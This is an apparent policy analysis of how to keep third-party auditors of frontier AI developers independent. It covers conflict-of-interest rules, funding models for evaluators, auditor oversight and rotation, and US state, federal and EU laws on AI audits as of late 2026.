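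Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the questions on the AEF-1 checklist. One question covers whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor, but none covers people who left recently, finished a consulting contract, or have a job offer. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

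One evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. Readers could learn about the talks from METR's own published disclosures, which are Bak-Coleman's source, but only because METR disclosed more than the checklist question required. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, whereas a stricter rule would have taken that person off the assessment.

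AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a developer from controlling an evaluator that assesses its competitor, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the developer owned in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works as an assessor at OpenAI. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether an evaluation meets the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects but had to rely on outward signs of independence because the contracts were not public.

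Brundage and colleagues want stronger rules, including cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. But many people who understand frontier AI have recently worked for a frontier developer, and many still own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs.

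Limits on income from one client are also hard to apply. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned when a single client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. A higher limit, or auditors with other kinds of customers, might solve this.

### Is it acceptable to take developers' money?

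Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from the companies they assess. METR refuses it and relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Apollo Research asks for a market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that AI evaluation should develop into an industry like more established ones. Apollo Research refuses payment that depends on the result, and accepts no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Its staff can't help evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest.

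Each source of money creates a different kind of pressure:

| Evaluator | Main source of money or support | Possible pressure |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus free access to developers' models | Keeping access, and donors' views or investments |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees for its evaluations | Repeat business |
| Transluce, in its OpenAI pilot | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Keeping access |
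| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025 | Investors' interests |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, about £66 million a year | Political priorities |

METR removes the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, which probably makes its reports easier to trust. But it still needs the companies' cooperation, and its donors may have their own interests. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose whether their donors have stakes in AI companies. A donor with a large stake in one developer might benefit from a harsh report about another, even if the donor and evaluator never discuss it.

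Fees have the advantage that companies pay for the checks their products make necessary, and an evaluator with many clients depends less on any one of them. The main problem with Apollo Research's position is that a fixed fee doesn't protect next year's contract. An evaluator can follow all of Apollo's rules and still know that a client might not hire it again after a critical report.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter asks for reasonable protection for evaluators against retaliatory lawsuits, and for "funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded" after reaching unflattering conclusions. It doesn't specify who would provide the money.

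### Who else could pay?

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pool into which AI companies would pay fees in advance on a sliding scale. A fund administrator, separate from both the companies and the evaluators, would choose and pay the evaluator for each assessment. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. Evaluators would be banned from selling advice to the companies they assess.

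Such a pool wouldn't need to be very large. If five companies each had annual revenue of $20 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the pool could pay for up to about 100 audits a year, far more than existing evaluators could carry out.

There are several other models, most of them already in use elsewhere:

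| Model | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator orders a review and the company pays | "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The regulator has to suspect a problem first, and sometimes lets the firm appoint the reviewer |
| A company pays into an irrevocable trust | Meta's Oversight Board, which began with $130 million for six years | The trust depends on the company for more money later |
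| Government and industry share the cost | The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | It needs public money and a firm separation between funders and reviewers |
| Insurers pay | Proposed for AI | Insurers may not cover the most extreme risks |

Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But this applies only to losses they have agreed to cover. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

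The compulsory pool is closest to what worked in Gujarat because the audited company neither chooses its auditor nor pays it directly. It also gives a lot of power to the fund administrator, who would become an obvious target for lobbying. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public body approve the fund's budget and an independent auditor check its accounts. Several of them work for AI evaluation organisations that could benefit from the fund. The pool also needs a law that makes companies contribute, because otherwise a company that disliked its evaluator could stop paying.

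### Who audits the auditors?

After the accounting fraud at Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The board sets standards, inspects samples of audits, and can fine auditors or bar them from the work. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB addresses this conflict of interest by making bad audits more likely to be discovered.

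The PCAOB's inspections seem to have improved audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whose home countries let the PCAOB inspect them with auditors whose countries didn't. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. These differences did not exist before the inspections began.

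Inspectors still found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

The PCAOB's experience with KPMG also shows why cooling-off periods matter. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG employees then reworked the files for some of those audits. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty.

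Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit whose standards the government approves, and it could pay more than a government agency and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the work, which would be especially useful for heavily redacted reports. Its board would have many members from outside both the AI industry and the auditing profession, and several governments could appoint members so that no single government controls the body.

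### When inspectors stay for years

Evaluators who work inside a company for years may learn much more about it, but they may also start to see things the way its staff do. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its own failures. His 2009 report, based on interviews with staff, described supervisors who deferred to the banks they oversaw and were afraid to speak up. One interviewee said they had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. The evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns the kind of on-site bank supervision that Dario Amodei cited as a model for AI.

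In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, and fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. The first finding is consistent with familiarity making auditors more lenient, though some factories may have improved between visits.

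Changing auditors too often also has drawbacks. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that accounting fraud was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, but did not increase when firms stayed for a long time. New auditors may miss fraud because they don't yet know what is normal for the company.

Many regulators therefore rotate people while keeping the organisation in place. The US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years, and American accounting rules require a new lead audit partner every five years. METR could do the same at Anthropic, though rotating a team of six is hard when so few people have the expertise. Rotation isn't enough by itself either, since Gujarat's existing system limited auditors to three years at a plant and they still filed false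 reports.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. The requirement is in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will also require them to publish summaries of their audits from 1 January 2028.

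The law requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with its provisions. The audits are therefore periodic, and the developer, rather than a public body, chooses the auditor. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier developers.

The audit also checks whether the company complied with the law, rather than whether its models are safe. A company that published a weak safety framework and followed it might well pass. Carly Tryens of AVERI, which endorsed the bill, has argued that such rules require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She wants lawmakers to be ambitious in requiring deep access.

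The other main laws rely more on reports from the companies themselves or on action by a regulator:

| Rule | How often | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | The auditor checks compliance, and the public gets a summary |
| California SB 53 | Reports with each new model, and usually every three months on risks from internal use | The state and the public get company reports, but no outside auditor gets a right of access |
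| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 | A new state office receives company reports, but the law requires no outside audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluations around releases, with monitoring afterwards | Qualified outside evaluators get "adequate" access to the model |
| EU AI Act | When the AI Office decides to act | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself |

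California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its risks. It does not require outside evaluation, so a developer can report that there was none.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to published statements, so it seems to cover lying to an evaluator. The law's penalty limit of $1 million per violation also applies.

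New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

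The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta did not sign it, but companies that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could matter a lot.

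The AI Act itself gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, much stronger powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Neither article explicitly gives the Commission the right to visit data centres or count chips, so a hidden model would still be hard to find.

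Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information or for refusing access to a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

The word "incomplete" lets the Commission fine a company that leaves out an alarming test, even if every document it hands over is genuine. The Commission can do this only if the request covered the missing test and somebody discovers that the test exists.

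### Voluntary licences, federal bills and the White House Accord

Several American states are also deciding who may call themselves an AI verifier. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official recognition by showing their expertise, independence and methods, but does not require developers to hire them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

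Connecticut is testing a scheme with up to five approved verifiers. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues them. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

Two federal proposals, neither of them law by late 2026, would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would also use licensed verifiers twice a year, and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would make it easier for verifiers to publish bad news about a rich company, but it would also cover verifiers who were careless. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

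The main federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and leading AI companies. According to Anthropic, which signed it, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues consider this self-regulation and warn that it could devalue independent verification, since companies can still choose and pay their own evaluators.

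Because the pledge is voluntary, it also gives evaluators no legal right to stay if a company ends the arrangement after an unwelcome report.
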